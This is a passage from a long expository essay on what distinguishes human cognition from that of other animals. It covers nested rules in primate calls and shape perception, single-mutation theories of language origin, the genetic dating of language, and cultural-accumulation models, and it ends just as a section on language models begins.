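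Some researchers think people use nested rules well beyond language. In *The language of geometry*, people watched a dot move around the corners of an octagon and predicted where it would go next. Adults and preschoolers noticed rotations and symmetries and combined them into larger patterns, as did adults from the Munduruku, an Amazonian people with few words for geometry and limited schooling. A person might remember eight positions as one square followed by the same square turned slightly. This description requires one rule inside another and is shorter than a list of all eight.

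Mathias Sablé-Meyer and colleagues (2021) looked for a similar difference between people and baboons. They showed subjects six four-sided figures, five of the same shape in different sizes and rotations, and had them find the sixth. People found it much more easily when the other five were regular, such as squares, than when they had no equal sides or parallel lines. This was true even of young children and of Himba adults in Namibia with little schooling. The baboons learned the task, but regularity did not give them the same advantage.

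The researchers proposed that people mentally describe shapes in a code of symbols, and that the description of a square is shorter than that of an irregular figure. If baboons have no such code, a square is no easier for them than an irregular figure. The result suggests that the human advantage extends to shapes. Knowing words for geometry can't easily explain this advantage, since people with little schooling had it too.

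But in *Crows recognize geometric regularity* (2025), Schmidbauer, Hahn and Nieder gave two carrion crows a similar task, and the crows did better with more regular shapes. Sensitivity to regularity therefore does not require human language or even a primate brain. The crows might use an inner code as people do, or their vision might be especially good at picking out symmetry and right angles. An experiment with single shapes can't easily distinguish these explanations, because a subject can notice that a figure is symmetrical without building it from nested rules.

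### Do orangutans nest their rhythms?

Nesting in the wild would tell us more about what animals do on their own than nesting learned through laboratory training. In *Recursive self-embedded vocal motifs in wild orangutans*, Adriano Lameira and colleagues claim to have found it in the loud "long calls" of male orangutans. They analysed 66 calls from ten males in Borneo. Each call is a series of regular pulses, about 1.7 seconds apart on average. Some pulses break up into shorter sounds that also come at regular intervals, typically between a tenth and a quarter of a second apart, so one regular rhythm occurs inside another.

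A later study found three nested levels in the alarm calls of female Sumatran orangutans. Popular Archaeology's *Wild orangutans show communication complexity thought to be uniquely human* explains that sounds combine into small groups, the groups into bouts, and the bouts into series, with a regular rhythm at every level. A bout lasts about 1.1 seconds and a series more than 8, according to *The rhythms of the forest orangutan*.

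Lameira and colleagues argue that breathing or vocal cord vibration would not easily produce this pattern. Three kinds of short sound, each with its own tempo, can occur within the same slower rhythm, and the fast and slow rhythms are not related by the simple ratios that vibrations tend to produce. The researchers do not claim that orangutan calls are equivalent to human sentences.

One of the study's reviewers nevertheless objected that the rhythms do not support its broader claims about recursion and the evolution of language. The objection is convincing about grammar. A clock that ticks every second and chimes every hour also has one regular rhythm inside another, but it can run two fixed cycles at once without a memory that grows. A listener also doesn't have to match an early sound in an orangutan's call with a particular later one, as an English listener has to match nouns with verbs.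 The calls show that apes can organise sounds on two or three levels, which may have been useful for the evolution of speech, but a regular grammar can also produce that structure.

### Do monkey and bonobo calls follow nested rules?

In September 2026, the linguist Remo Nitschke and his colleagues tested for supra-regular grammar more directly in *Supra-regular recursion in primate vocal sequences*, using recordings of common marmosets, olive colobus monkeys and bonobos. According to Cockerill (2026), in *Primate Communication May Follow Grammar Patterns Once Thought Uniquely Human*, they compared two probabilistic models of each species' calls: a regular grammar, which treats a sequence as a chain, and a context-free grammar, which allows groups inside groups. Each grammar assigns a probability to every possible sequence, and the better grammar is the one that makes the recorded sequences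 more probable.

Suppose an animal has two calls, a and b. In the regular grammar, a sequence starts with a. After each a, the next call is equally likely to be another a or a b, and after each b, the sequence is equally likely to stop or continue with another b. In the nested grammar, a sequence starts as ab, and at each step the animal is equally likely to stop or to add another a at the front and another b at the end.

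| Sequence | Probability under the regular grammar | Probability under the nested grammar |
|---|---|---|
| ab | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| aabb | 1/16 | 1/4 |
| aab | 1/8 | 0 |

The nested grammar makes aabb four times as probable as the alternative does, so ten recordings of aabb would favour the nested grammar by a factor of four to the power of ten, or about a million. A single aab would rule this nested grammar out. Real grammars allow more variation, but a few sequences can still make a large difference when there are few recordings.

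Nitschke and colleagues first checked their method on human recordings, then found signs of supra-regular grammar in all three primate species, though the evidence does not point to nesting throughout. In an April talk, *A Comparative Study of Primate Communication Systems*, Nitschke (2026) said that some of the primate data showed signs of both regular and supra-regular grammars and fitted neither alone. The September paper likewise concludes that supra-regular grammars most likely produce "some parts of call sequences".

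The datasets were small, so researchers need to check whether the pattern holds in more recordings. Even then, this kind of comparison could not prove that the animals' brains use nested rules. Every recorded sequence has a finite length, so a regular grammar with enough memory states could reproduce them all. The study can show only that nested rules describe the calls better than the regular rules tested.

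Researchers also don't know what the groups within these sequences mean, if they mean anything. Nitschke and colleagues acknowledge that the structure might be purely formal, like that of music or birdsong. Listeners may not need this structure. *A primate grammar enabling incremental processing* found that the first few calls in an olive colobus's alarm sequence distinguish urgent dangers, so another monkey could react without working out how the rest fits together.

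If the result holds up, the ability to produce nested sequences is probably much older than humans, since marmosets are only distant relatives of apes. Nitschke and colleagues think this would mean that syntax was not the decisive step towards language. A defender of Merge could reply that the decisive step was giving nested structures meaning. That reply would still attribute the human advantage to language, but nesting alone would no longer be the single step that produced it.

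### Can animals reason about relations between relations?

Derek Penn, Keith Holyoak and Daniel Povinelli proposed a broader difference in *Darwin's Mistake* (2008). They argued that animals can perceive relations between things, such as whether two objects look alike, but that only humans reason about relations between relations, as they must to draw an analogy between doghouses and birdhouses. They thought this ability also underlies human reasoning about unseen causes and other minds. On their view, humans reorganise what they perceive in a way that apes cannot.

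A common test shows an animal a sample such as AA, then lets it choose between BB and CD. No letter in the sample appears in either option, so the animal has to notice that the items in BB match each other, as they do in AA. Symbols for "same" and "different" may help chimpanzees here by letting them treat a relation as an object. A chimpanzee that thinks of the "same" symbol when it sees AA, and again when it sees BB, only has to match two symbols.

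This is perhaps the clearest example in animals of how a word could improve thinking, and it fits the language account well. But crows have passed such tests without symbols. Anna Smirnova and colleagues (2015) had trained two hooded crows only to match pictures that were identical or shared a colour, shape or number of items. The birds then matched pairs by the relation between the items in each pair, without further training.

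Penn and colleagues object that an animal could pass such tests by choosing the option with the same amount of variety as the sample, since the two items in AA are the same and those in CD differ. This objection doesn't apply as easily to the results from Sarah, a chimpanzee whom David Premack's team had taught to use plastic symbols. She could complete analogies such as "lock is to key as can is to can opener", where the objects in each pair look different and the answer depends on what one does to the other.

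Sarah's success is evidence against the claim that an ape's brain cannot compare relations at all. But she was one ape with years of training, so it doesn't show that wild chimpanzees compare relations. If other apes can also learn to do this with symbols, the human advantage may lie in how early and easily people do it, and in having thousands of words to do it with.

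## Did human language arise in one step?

An ability that a species either has or lacks may still have taken a very long time to evolve. Some linguists infer that Merge, the operation that joins two elements into a unit that can itself join others, must have appeared all at once because it is simple to describe. If they are right, a single lucky accident may separate people from other animals. If language instead grew out of many smaller changes, some of them may have left traces in fossils, tools and genes.

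### Why might one mutation have been enough?

The computer scientist Robert Berwick and Noam Chomsky argued for a single mutation in *Why Only Us* (2016). They think there is no intermediate stage between a mind that can't reuse the results of Merge and one that can. Martins and Boeckx (2019), in *Language evolution and complexity considerations*, call this the "no half-Merge" argument and reject it.

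The case also depends on archaeology. *How Could Language Have Evolved?* (Bolhuis, Tattersall, Chomsky and Berwick, 2014) treats symbolic objects as the best available sign of language. It excludes stone tools because people can learn to make them by imitation. The earliest symbolic objects it considers undisputed are pierced shell beads from about 100,000 years ago and engraved plaques from about 80,000 years ago. Anatomically modern humans had existed for about 100,000 years when the beads were made. The paper also notes that a child from England who grew up in northern Alaska would easily learn the local language, so the capacity for language has probably changed little since it appeared.

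Supporters of a one-step origin date it to between 200,000 and 60,000 years ago, most likely about 80,000, according to *A bounded hierarchy framework for the evolution of syntax* (2025). Berwick and Chomsky argue that this period was too short for several mutations to arise and spread.

### Does Merge have parts?

Martins and Boeckx reply that we can infer little about the brain circuits and genes behind a mind from a simple description of what it does. Nobody concludes that counting or walking on two legs came from one mutation, though half of either is also hard to imagine. They know of no species in which a new behaviour came from a single mutation.

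Martins and Boeckx also think that Merge could have evolved in two steps. External Merge joins separate items, such as "the" and "book". Internal Merge takes an item from inside a phrase and joins it to the whole phrase, which is how "what" gets to the front of "what boys eat". They connect internal Merge with sentences in which the links between words cross. In the Swiss German for "we helped Hans paint the house", "Hans" and "the house" come first, and their verbs, "helped" and "paint", follow in the same order. Keeping track of crossed links takes more memory than nested ones, so this ability might have evolved thousands of years later.

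In *All or nothing*, Berwick and Chomsky (2019) answer that plain joining is simpler than either of these versions, because each adds a condition about where the items come from. They also show that internal Merge produces nested links in ordinary sentences such as "Where are you going?", so it doesn't correspond specifically to crossed links.

This is a good answer to the two-step proposal, but it doesn't establish that Merge came from one mutation, because evolution need not follow the shortest description. *Minimalism in the Light of Biology* (2019) makes the related objection that joining items, doing so repeatedly and moving them are separate properties, even if linguists give them one name. Berwick and Chomsky accept that a simple operation can have a complicated history and that many evolutionary steps came before Merge, but they insist that Merge itself was a single step.

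### How likely is one very large mutation?

de Boer, Thompson and colleagues (2020), in *Evolutionary Dynamics Do Not Motivate a Single-Mutant Theory of Human Language*, tested the argument about time. They accepted Berwick and Chomsky's assumptions, including a period of about 100,000 years and a breeding population of at most about 15,000.

In the model, a mutation's benefit is how many more children its carriers have. A gain of 0.1 means 10% more children on average, and a gain of 1 means twice as many. To change the whole species, a mutation has to occur and then spread from one person to everyone. Most new mutations die out by chance, even helpful ones.

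Large gains are much rarer than small ones. In the model, the chance that a beneficial mutation has a gain of at least *s* is e^(−30*s*). Its chance of then spreading to everyone is about 1 − e^(−2*s*/(2 + *s*)). The table lists values from these formulas.

| Gain | Share of beneficial mutations with at least this gain | Chance that a mutation with this gain spreads to everyone |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 in 20 | 9% |
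| 0.2 | 1 in 400 | 17% |
| 0.4 | 1 in 160,000 | 28% |
| 1 | 1 in 10 trillion | 49% |

A mutation that doubles the number of children a person has is about five times as likely to spread as one that adds 10%, but it is about 500 billion times rarer. Suppose, very generously, that all 15,000 people had a new beneficial mutation in each of the 4,000 generations in 100,000 years. The chance that at least one of these 60 million mutations doubled the number of children would still be about 1 in 180,000.

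Several smaller mutations can spread at the same time, and if one dies out, another with a similar effect will probably turn up. When de Boer and his co-authors simulated how a population might reach a total gain of 1, the population took several steps, and almost every run included at least one step with a gain between 0.1 and 0.4. They conclude that a moderate number of medium-sized mutations is the most likely route.

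The exact odds are uncertain because the number 30 in the first formula comes from a small set of data on viruses. Nobody has comparable data for people. The virus data suggested a value between 37 and 53, which would make large mutations even rarer, but the researchers chose 30 to avoid being unfair to the single-mutation theory.

A more serious limitation is that the model assumes useful smaller steps exist. If Merge has no parts, ten mutations can't each supply a tenth of it. The model is therefore an argument against the claim that there was too little time for several mutations, but not against the claim that half of Merge is impossible.

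### When did people first have language?

Language leaves no fossils, so researchers infer its age from indirect evidence. *On the Evolving Biology of Language* connects early stone tools with the size of their makers' brains. The table combines the paper's figures with other approximate dates.

| Years ago | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 3 million | Stone tools in Kenya, probably made by a species with a brain of about 430 cubic centimetres |
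| Just under 2 million | *Homo erectus*, with a brain of about 1,000 cubic centimetres and, later, more refined tools |
| 300,000–200,000 | Early *Homo sapiens* |
| 100,000 | Shell beads at several sites |
| 80,000 | Engraved plaques |
| 12,000 | Farming |
| 6,000 | Cities |

Brain size may have grown less steadily than it appears. Bolhuis and his co-authors warn that figures for this growth mix several separate lines of human species, so part of the increase probably reflects the success of species that already had larger brains.

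In *Linguistic capacity was present in the Homo sapiens population*, Miyagawa, DeSalle and colleagues (2025) used genetics instead. The earliest known split among living human populations separated the ancestors of the Khoisan peoples of southern Africa from everyone else. Both branches have full languages, and their children can learn each other's. If the capacity for language had evolved after the split, we would expect some populations to lack it. The researchers estimated from 15 genetic studies that the split happened about 135,000 years ago, so people must have had the capacity by then.

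This gives only a latest possible date. The same reasoning works for any ability that all human populations share, and *Musical capacity was present in Homo sapiens 135 thousand years ago* (2026) applies it to music. The date of the split is also uncertain, since the individual studies allowed dates from 53,000 to 210,000 years ago.

It may be much older still. *Homo sapiens-specific evolution unveiled by ancient southern African genomes* (Jakobsson, Bernhardsson and colleagues, 2025) reports DNA sequences from 28 people who lived in southern Africa between about 10,200 and 150 years ago. The oldest lived before the migrations of recent millennia, which make early population splits hard to detect in living people's DNA. The researchers put the deepest split at about 300,000 years ago. A later mutation could still have reached both branches if the two kept mixing, but the researchers think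 mixing into southern Africa was unlikely from some 150,000–200,000 years ago until about 1,300 years ago.

If that is right, people probably had the capacity for language by 150,000 years ago, and perhaps by 300,000. A single mutation could still have produced it, but not as recently as 80,000 years ago. People would have had language for at least 50,000 years before symbolic objects became common, so the late spread of these objects is poor evidence that language came late.

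Miyagawa and colleagues suggest that language eventually made symbolic behaviour routine, from about 100,000 years ago. They acknowledge that Neanderthals sometimes buried their dead and decorated their bodies, and that many archaeologists think modern behaviour built up gradually. Blessing (2025) uses the Neanderthal evidence to argue that researchers should treat modern biology and modern behaviour as separate questions, since people who could have made beads may not have made any.

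Others think language is older than *Homo sapiens*. Dediu and Levinson (2013), in *On the antiquity of language*, argue that Neanderthals had something like modern speech, and that such speech goes back at least to their common ancestor with modern humans, about half a million years ago. According to the blog post *The origin of human language*, the linguist Daniel Everett believes that *Homo erectus* was equipped for speech 1.5 million years ago. The proposed dates differ by a factor of almost twenty.

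### Is there a gene for language?

In 2001, researchers found that a rare mutation in the gene FOXP2 caused severe speech problems in the KE family, a large British family. The human FOXP2 protein also differs from the chimpanzee version in two places. A recent change in FOXP2 therefore looked like a good candidate for what gave people language.

That story has not held up. *What enables human language?* (Arnon, Carmel and colleagues, 2025) explains that the mutation mainly disturbs the coordinated mouth and face movements of speech. Fish, birds and reptiles have similar versions of the gene, and young zebra finches learn their songs badly if researchers reduce the gene's activity in one part of the brain. Neanderthals and Denisovans, another extinct group of humans, had both human changes to the gene, which arose between six million and 600,000 years ago. Later studies of more diverse human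 genomes found no sign of recent selection for these changes.

A newer candidate is NOVA1, a gene that helps control how brain cells process genetic messages. *A humanized NOVA1 splicing factor alters mouse vocal communications* (Tajima, Vargas and colleagues, 2025) examines a change in one amino acid of its protein. The modern version appeared in all but six of 650,058 human sequences, while three Neanderthals and a Denisovan had the older version. Mice given the modern version developed normally but made different calls as pups and as adults.

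Unlike the FOXP2 changes, this change seems to be unique to modern humans. But different calls in mice are weak evidence for an effect on grammar, and experiments on lab-grown human brain tissue have given conflicting results about whether the change has any effect. The six unusual sequences came from anonymous samples, so nobody can check whether the people who provided them speak normally.

The evidence that natural selection favoured the change is also modest. Tajima and colleagues estimate the change's gain at 0.00082, less than a thousandth of the gain of 1 that de Boer's team used for the single mutation. If the estimate is roughly right, the NOVA1 change may have helped with speech, but its advantage was far too small to fit the single-mutation theory.

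Candidate genetic changes also tend to fail when researchers look at more people. A change in the gene TKTL1, which may increase the number of neurons in the front of the brain, seemed to be almost universal in modern humans, but Jakobsson and colleagues report that 32% of the gene copies in a sample of living Khoe-San people are the older version, which Neanderthals also had. The protein changes that are universal in their data affect kidney genes unusually often. The researchers think many different combinations of genes can produce a modern human, though they add that the important changes may lie in DNA that controls when genes are active, which is harder to study.

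### What if language has several parts?

Arnon and nine colleagues reject single-cause explanations. They think language combines several abilities, each with its own history, and they examine three. The first is learning new sounds by listening, which songbirds, bats, elephants, whales and seals can do but apes do poorly. The second is organising signs into a structure. The third is social and includes a strong desire to share information, which other animals rarely show. One of the ten is Tecumseh Fitch, who co-wrote the 2002 paper suggesting that recursion might be the only part of language unique to humans.

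On this view, culture explains much of how language arose. Children don't invent a full language alone, as homesign shows, but successive groups of learners can build one. In computer models, a slight preference for certain kinds of language grows stronger as each generation learns from the last, until it has the same effect as a strict inborn rule. Genes may therefore not need to specify grammar in much detail. As languages become more complex, people who learn them easily also gain an advantage, so genetic and cultural changes can reinforce each other.

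In *Cross-modular integration and the missing mechanism in biocultural accounts of language*, Shi, Jiang and Pei (2026) object that a list of abilities doesn't explain how those abilities came to work as one system. They suggest that the hippocampus, a brain structure important for memory, helps connect the abilities. People with hippocampal damage have trouble adapting what they say to what a listener knows.

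The objection is also compatible with a fairly sudden change. Even if most of the parts were ancient, language could have become far more powerful once the last part was in place, or once the brain connected them. But a long history of small steps makes it less likely that one inborn ability, absent in all other animals, explains everything.

### Why did cities and science come so late?

If greater capacity was enough for advanced technology, it is hard to explain why people took so long to develop it. The human brain had reached about its modern size by the time of early *Homo sapiens*, but farming began only about 12,000 years ago. A memory threshold, as in Cantlon and Piantadosi's model, could explain why an ability appeared suddenly, but not why people already past the threshold went on foraging for more than 100,000 years.

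The language account has much the same problem. If people could already talk 135,000 years ago, about 91% of the time since then passed before anyone farmed. If they could talk 300,000 years ago, the figure is 96%. A more recent origin would shorten the gap, but the brain had finished most of its growth by then, so language could not have caused that growth. If *Homo erectus* could talk, language might have helped to drive the growth, but people would have talked for well over a million years without building a city.

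The anthropologist Joseph Henrich, who co-wrote *The cultural niche*, told Harvard Magazine that the brain grew because people needed to store more and more knowledge learned from others. He thinks language probably began with a few gestures, then gained symbols and later grammar, and that each improvement made it easier to pass on knowledge. In his view, neither brains nor language came first. If he is right, modern brains and full languages could have existed long before farming or science, because people still had to accumulate the knowledge that farming and science required.

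## How much of the difference is culture?

Henrich and Tomasello both defend the culture account, but Henrich stresses that knowledge had to build up before anyone could farm, while Tomasello starts with the individual child. Tomasello, Herrmann and colleagues argued that children depend on their social skills to absorb a culture. If so, a child who grew up outside any human culture should develop few distinctively human mental skills. Adult homesigners don't test this prediction, because they live inside a culture even though they lack its language.

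Boyd, Richerson and Henrich put more weight on the group. People copy methods that work, often without knowing why they work, so a method can improve over generations without anyone having designed it. Henrich points out in Harvard Magazine that ants adapted to different places by splitting into 14,000 species, while humans adapted to places from the equator to the Arctic as a single species by changing their houses, boats and weapons.

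### Why did stranded explorers fail?

Henrich's best-known evidence comes from European explorers stranded in places like the Arctic and Australia. They often could not find food, travel or make suitable clothes, though local people had lived there comfortably for thousands of years.

In 1861, for example, Robert Burke, William Wills and John King ran out of supplies at Cooper Creek in the Australian interior. The local Yandruwandha people gave them fish and cakes made from a fern called nardoo. The explorers later ground nardoo themselves, but they probably skipped steps that make it safe to live on. Raw nardoo contains an enzyme that destroys vitamin B1. Burke and Wills died. King joined the Yandruwandha, who fed him until a search party arrived more than two months later.

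The comparison is useful because the explorers and the locals had the same kind of brain. Intelligence was not enough, because a starving man did not have time to work out for himself how to prepare nardoo.

But both groups were human, so the comparison is little help in judging how far humans differ from apes. A defender of the capacity account would add that the explorers could learn things no ape could. They used maps and compasses, kept diaries, and could have learned to prepare nardoo too, given enough time and a willing teacher. The Yandruwandha also needed human minds to learn the local knowledge that kept them alive.

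### Why would there be a threshold?

Other animals also learn from each other, so anyone who attributes the difference to culture has to explain why only human knowledge grew so much. One answer is that knowledge grows this way only above a threshold.

If a technique has probability *p* of surviving from one generation to the next, it lasts 1/(1 − *p*) generations on average, which is 2 generations if *p* is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. Going from 0.9 to 0.99 makes such a large difference because it cuts the risk of loss in each generation from 10% to 1%.

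If a group invents one technique per generation, its stock will stop growing once it also loses one per generation. That could happen at 2, 10 or 100 techniques, depending on how well its members copy each other. Better copying raises this limit but doesn't remove it.

The ceiling disappears if old techniques lead to new ones. If each existing technique produces *c* new ones per generation on average, the stock is multiplied by *p* + *c* every generation. It therefore grows only if *c* is greater than 1 − *p*, which means that people invent techniques faster than they lose them. Here is what happens to a stock of 100 techniques over 100 generations if *c* is 0.05.

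| Chance of passing on a technique | Average lifetime in generations | Techniques after 100 generations |
|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 10 | About 1 |
| 0.94 | 17 | 37 |
| 0.96 | 25 | 270 |
| 0.99 | 100 | About 5,000 |

The groups on either side of the 0.95 threshold differ by only two percentage points in how reliably they pass things on, yet one is slowly losing its culture while the other is building on it. A modest difference in learning could therefore produce what looks like an all-or-nothing difference between species, without any ability having appeared in one step.

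The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured *p* or *c* for apes or early humans. But the idea may help explain why Oldowan tools, the oldest widespread type of stone tool, changed little for about 700,000 years. *Experimental evidence for the co-evolution of hominin tool-making teaching and language* (Morgan, Uomini and colleagues, 2015) suggests that their makers may have lost innovations faster than they could spread them.

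### Can a group be too small to keep its skills?

In 2004, Henrich proposed that population size matters too. His example was Tasmania, which rising seas cut off from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago. When Europeans arrived, the island had perhaps 4,000 people and a very simple set of tools, although earlier Tasmanians had made bone tools and eaten fish.

In his model, *N* people each try to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most do worse than that person, but a lucky or gifted few do better. If α is how far a typical copy falls short and β is how much copies vary, average skill changes in each generation by

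−α + β(ln *N* + 0.577).

The first term is the loss from imperfect copying. The second is the gain from having many people try, because the best of many attempts is usually better than the best of a few. A skill stays at the same level when the total is zero, which requires a population of e^(α/β − 0.577). That is about 80 people for an easy skill with α/β equal to 5, about 620 if the ratio is 7, and about 4,600 if it is 9. A population that fell from 10,000 to 4,000 would therefore begin to lose its hardest skills while still improving the easier ones.

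The anthropologist Dwight Read objected that hunter-gatherers' toolkits depend more on their environment than on population size, so the Tasmanians may have given up tools that were no longer worth making. In 2016, Krist Vaesen and his colleagues added that in the model, everyone can find and copy the most skilled person. If people learn mostly from their parents, a larger population helps much less. They also found the evidence from real hunter-gatherer groups inconsistent.

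Henrich's theory is about how many people exchange ideas, not just how many there are. He told Harvard Magazine that larger Pacific island populations had more sophisticated fishing tools, and that innovation in Britain rose after 1840, when anyone could send a letter for a penny. These examples support a link between contact and invention, but they are weaker evidence for the model's claim that a small group will lose what it already knows, which the Tasmanian case was meant to show.

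### How much does language improve copying?

Language might have helped humans cross the threshold if reliable copying matters most. Morgan and colleagues tested this by having 184 students learn to strike sharp flakes from a lump of flint. The students learned in chains of up to five or ten people. A trained experimenter taught the first student in each chain, who then taught the second, and so on. Each lesson lasted five minutes.

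In one condition, students saw only the flakes their tutor had made. In another, they watched the tutor work. In "basic teaching", the tutor could also slow down and adjust the student's grip. The fourth condition added gestures, and the fifth added speech. These are the estimated results for the first student in a chain.

| What the student had | Total quality of flakes | Usable flakes, % | Chance that a blow made a usable flake, % |
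|---|---|---|---|
| Finished flakes only | 13.0 | 55 | 3 |
| Watching | 15.7 | 58 | 4 |
| Basic teaching | 15.4 | 72 | 6 |
| Gestures | 19.8 | 72 | 7 |
| Gestures and speech | 23.6 | 73 | 10 |

Watching helped little, perhaps because the blow is too fast to follow. Speech let tutors name things that are hard to see, such as the angle of the blow.

But by the fifth student, the groups performed about equally, and tutors' statements about the angle had soon become unreliable. Morgan and colleagues attribute this to the short lessons, and think practice between lessons would have preserved more. That is plausible, but it means the experiment showed that speech speeds up learning, not that it preserves a skill over generations.

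It is also unclear how much of the benefit came from speech. Cataldo, Migliano and Vinicius (2018), in *Speech, stone tool-making and the evolution of language*, taught 71 people flint-knapping and included a group whose tutor spoke but did not gesture. On average, 19% of that group's flakes were usable, not significantly more than the 15% for people who got no instruction. The average was 27% with gestures alone and 30% with speech and gestures, and these did not differ significantly either. They note that earlier studies of more advanced stone tools also found no clear advantage for speech over gesture.

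These results concern speech rather than language. Gestures can form a full language, as sign languages show, and the gesturing tutors had been using language all their lives. Tutors can also demonstrate flint-knapping in front of the learner. Words should help more with things a tutor can't demonstrate, such as where to find water in a drought or what happened to someone who ate a certain plant. Nobody has compared the two kinds of knowledge in the same experiment.

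Talk may also preserve little knowledge unless people can store what they produce. In *TerraLingua* (2026), a simulation with AI agents, culture accumulated when agents could reuse each other's stored work, but hardly at all when they could only exchange messages.

### Can animals copy what they could not invent?

Two experiments published in March 2024 challenge many researchers' view that only humans could learn from others a skill too difficult to invent alone.

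van Leeuwen, DeTroy and colleagues (2024), in *Chimpanzees use social information to acquire a skill they fail to innovate*, put a peanut dispenser in the enclosures of two groups of chimpanzees in Zambia, 66 animals in all. To get peanuts, a chimpanzee had to fetch a wooden ball, pull out a drawer, hold it open, put the ball in and push the drawer back. None managed it in three months, though they broke into the dispenser twice. The researchers then trained one female in each group and let her use it in front of the others.

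Over the next two months, 14 other chimpanzees learned the method. All had seen it work at least nine times, and those who had seen it more often tended to learn sooner. But one chimpanzee, Rachel, succeeded after nine observations, while another, Renate, saw 406 successes and never learned. Van Leeuwen and colleagues can't tell whether the learners copied the actions or only learned which objects mattered.

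Bridges, Royka and colleagues (2024), in *Bumblebees socially learn behaviour too complex to innovate alone*, gave bees boxes containing sugar water. To reach it, a bee had to push a blue tab out of the way and then push a red tab. Three colonies had access to the boxes for 12 or 24 days, and no bee opened one. The trained demonstrators learned the first step only because the experimenters temporarily put sugar behind the blue tab. Five of 15 untrained bees then learned the whole sequence by foraging alongside a demonstrator, without that extra reward.

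If bumblebees can copy something they could not invent, that ability can't be what makes human culture special. But it doesn't follow that bees or chimpanzees could build a culture like ours. In both experiments, people designed the technique and taught it to the first animal, and no later animal added an improvement for others to copy. The experiments show that a difficult skill can spread, but cumulative culture also requires animals to improve on what they copy.

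Apes also fail to learn some skills that were important in human history. *Naïve, adult, captive chimpanzees do not socially learn* reports that chimpanzees did not learn to make or use sharp stone tools, even after demonstrations. However, the chimpanzees may have been at a disadvantage because the demonstrator was human.

There is some evidence that animals improve on what others knew. *The growing methodological toolkit for identifying and studying social learning and culture* describes bighorn sheep that people moved to new areas. The sheep did not migrate at first, but over decades and generations their migrations grew longer and they got better at reaching fresh grass. Homing pigeons also find shorter routes when inexperienced birds repeatedly replace one member of a pair, though Bridges and colleagues note that a single pigeon could in principle have found the same routes.

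### Does human culture differ by never stopping?

Such findings led Thomas Morgan, who also led the flint-knapping experiment, to look for a different explanation. In *Human culture is uniquely open-ended rather than uniquely cumulative*, Morgan and Feldman (2024) accept that animal cultures can accumulate changes and pass them on faithfully. They argue that human culture is different because it has no obvious limit to what it can come to include.

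The Conversation's *How are Humans Different From Other Animals?* gives the example of chimpanzees looking for the best rock to crack nuts. Over generations, they might learn which rocks are hardest and easiest to grip, but eventually no rock would be much better than the ones they already use. A person can make a better nutcracker by tying the rock to a stick, and can then use the same idea to make handles for axes, spears and paintbrushes. In the threshold calculation, this is a higher *c*, because one invention leads to others.

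Morgan suspects that animals stop because they can't easily imagine long sequences or goals within goals. His example in ASU News' *What makes human culture unique?* (2024) is making breakfast for his sons, which involves gathering the equipment, cooking and serving, each with its own steps in a certain order. This resembles the nesting linguists find in sentences, but it could also depend on having enough memory to keep track of the steps. Morgan and Feldman's proposal therefore describes what is special about human culture without settling whether language or greater capacity made it possible.

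Open-endedness also doesn't guarantee growth. Winters and Charbonneau (2025), in *Modelling the emergence of open-ended technological evolution*, simulate a society's technology and its goals as two strings of ones and zeros that can change and get longer. The better the strings match, the more resources the society has for further changes. If both have length *C* and a share *E* of them matches, its resources are *CE* − *C*(1 − *E*). A society with strings of length 20 and a 90% match has 16 units, and one with strings of length 200 has 160. At a 50% match, both have none. More ambitious goals therefore bring a society more resources only if its technology keeps up with them.

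Most simulated societies ran out of resources. Open-ended growth was very rare and happened only when technology and goals changed in response to each other, with enough randomness to keep both changing. If real societies are similar, people could have been fully able to learn from each other and still have spent most of their history without rapid technological growth.

Researchers also disagree about how much faithful copying matters. The philosopher Kim Sterelny thinks others have exaggerated its role, because people also learn by practising in surroundings that earlier generations have shaped. Moore and Tennie (2025), in *Know-How Copying Is Fundamental to Human Culture*, accept that such surroundings are important but insist that people still need to copy know-how. If Sterelny is right, chimpanzees' trouble with copying explains less of the gap than Tomasello supposes.

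### Is this a rival to the language account?

The two accounts compete if the question is whether culture or language came first. *The origins of language in teaching* (2016) argues that skills such as toolmaking created the need for language. Inborn calls are enough for an animal that always has the same things to communicate, but a species whose skills keep changing needs signals it can learn. On this view, some culture was accumulating before anyone could talk.

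The archaeological record offers some support. Colagè and d'Errico (2025), in *An empirically-based scenario for the evolution of cultural transmission*, estimated how much guidance a learner would have needed for each of 103 skills and practices from the last 3.3 million years. They conclude that people could explain things to each other at least 600,000 years ago, perhaps with gestures and sounds, and that the period from 200,000 to 100,000 years ago was crucial for modern language. But they had to judge how hard each skill was to learn, and they acknowledge that a modern archaeologist may find different things difficult than the original learners did.

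Once language exists, it is much harder to separate from culture. Number words, for example, belong to both. For that stage of history, it probably makes little sense to ask whether language or culture made the difference.

The accounts still have different implications for Skalse's one-shot advantage. If the culture account is right, language could have improved gradually, and the sudden change would have come when knowledge began to accumulate faster than people lost it.

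### Would orangutans with language outcompete people without it?

The same calculation makes it easier to assess Skalse's suggestion that they might. Suppose humans without language are more inventive, with *c* at 0.05, but pass on only 90% of their techniques. Their stock shrinks by 5% per generation. Orangutans with language might have a *c* of only 0.02 but pass on 99%, so their stock would grow by 1% per generation, and in time they would know far more than the humans.

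The suggestion is therefore coherent, but the result depends on numbers that nobody knows. If the orangutans passed on 97% instead of 99%, their stock would shrink too. They might well forget more than people do, since apes learn slowly in most experiments. Wild orangutans also spend much of their time alone, so they have few others to learn from. Even Kanzi used only a few hundred symbols, so it may not be possible to give an ape full language without changing the rest of its mind.

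Researchers could find out more by teaching symbols to a group of apes and seeing whether they passed them on. Something like this happened in the 1980s with Loulis, a young chimpanzee who learned about fifty signs from Washoe, his adoptive mother, and other signing chimpanzees, while people avoided nearly all signing in front of him. This shows that apes can learn signs from each other, but not that they would use them to teach skills. Researchers could test that by giving the peanut dispenser to signing and non-signing groups and seeing which group kept the method longer as new animals replaced old ones.

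The other half of the comparison is harder to test. An experimenter can stop people from speaking, but can't take away what language has already taught them. Deaf children who grow up together don't provide a test either, because they soon create a language. The best evidence may come from extinct human relatives. If archaeologists could show that some of them had no language but still improved their tools over many generations, the humans without language that Skalse imagines would be stronger competitors than he supposes.

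## What do language models show about learning from language?

Training a language model is similar to giving an ape a full language to see what it would do with it, which nobody has done. Language models, such as Claude, GPT and Gemini, are neural networks that learn mainly by predicting text. They have no ape brain, body or childhood, yet they acquire a wide range of abilities. If most of these abilities come from the text, language can supply much of what we call intelligence, even to a learner very unlike a person.

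### Why would predicting words teach so much?

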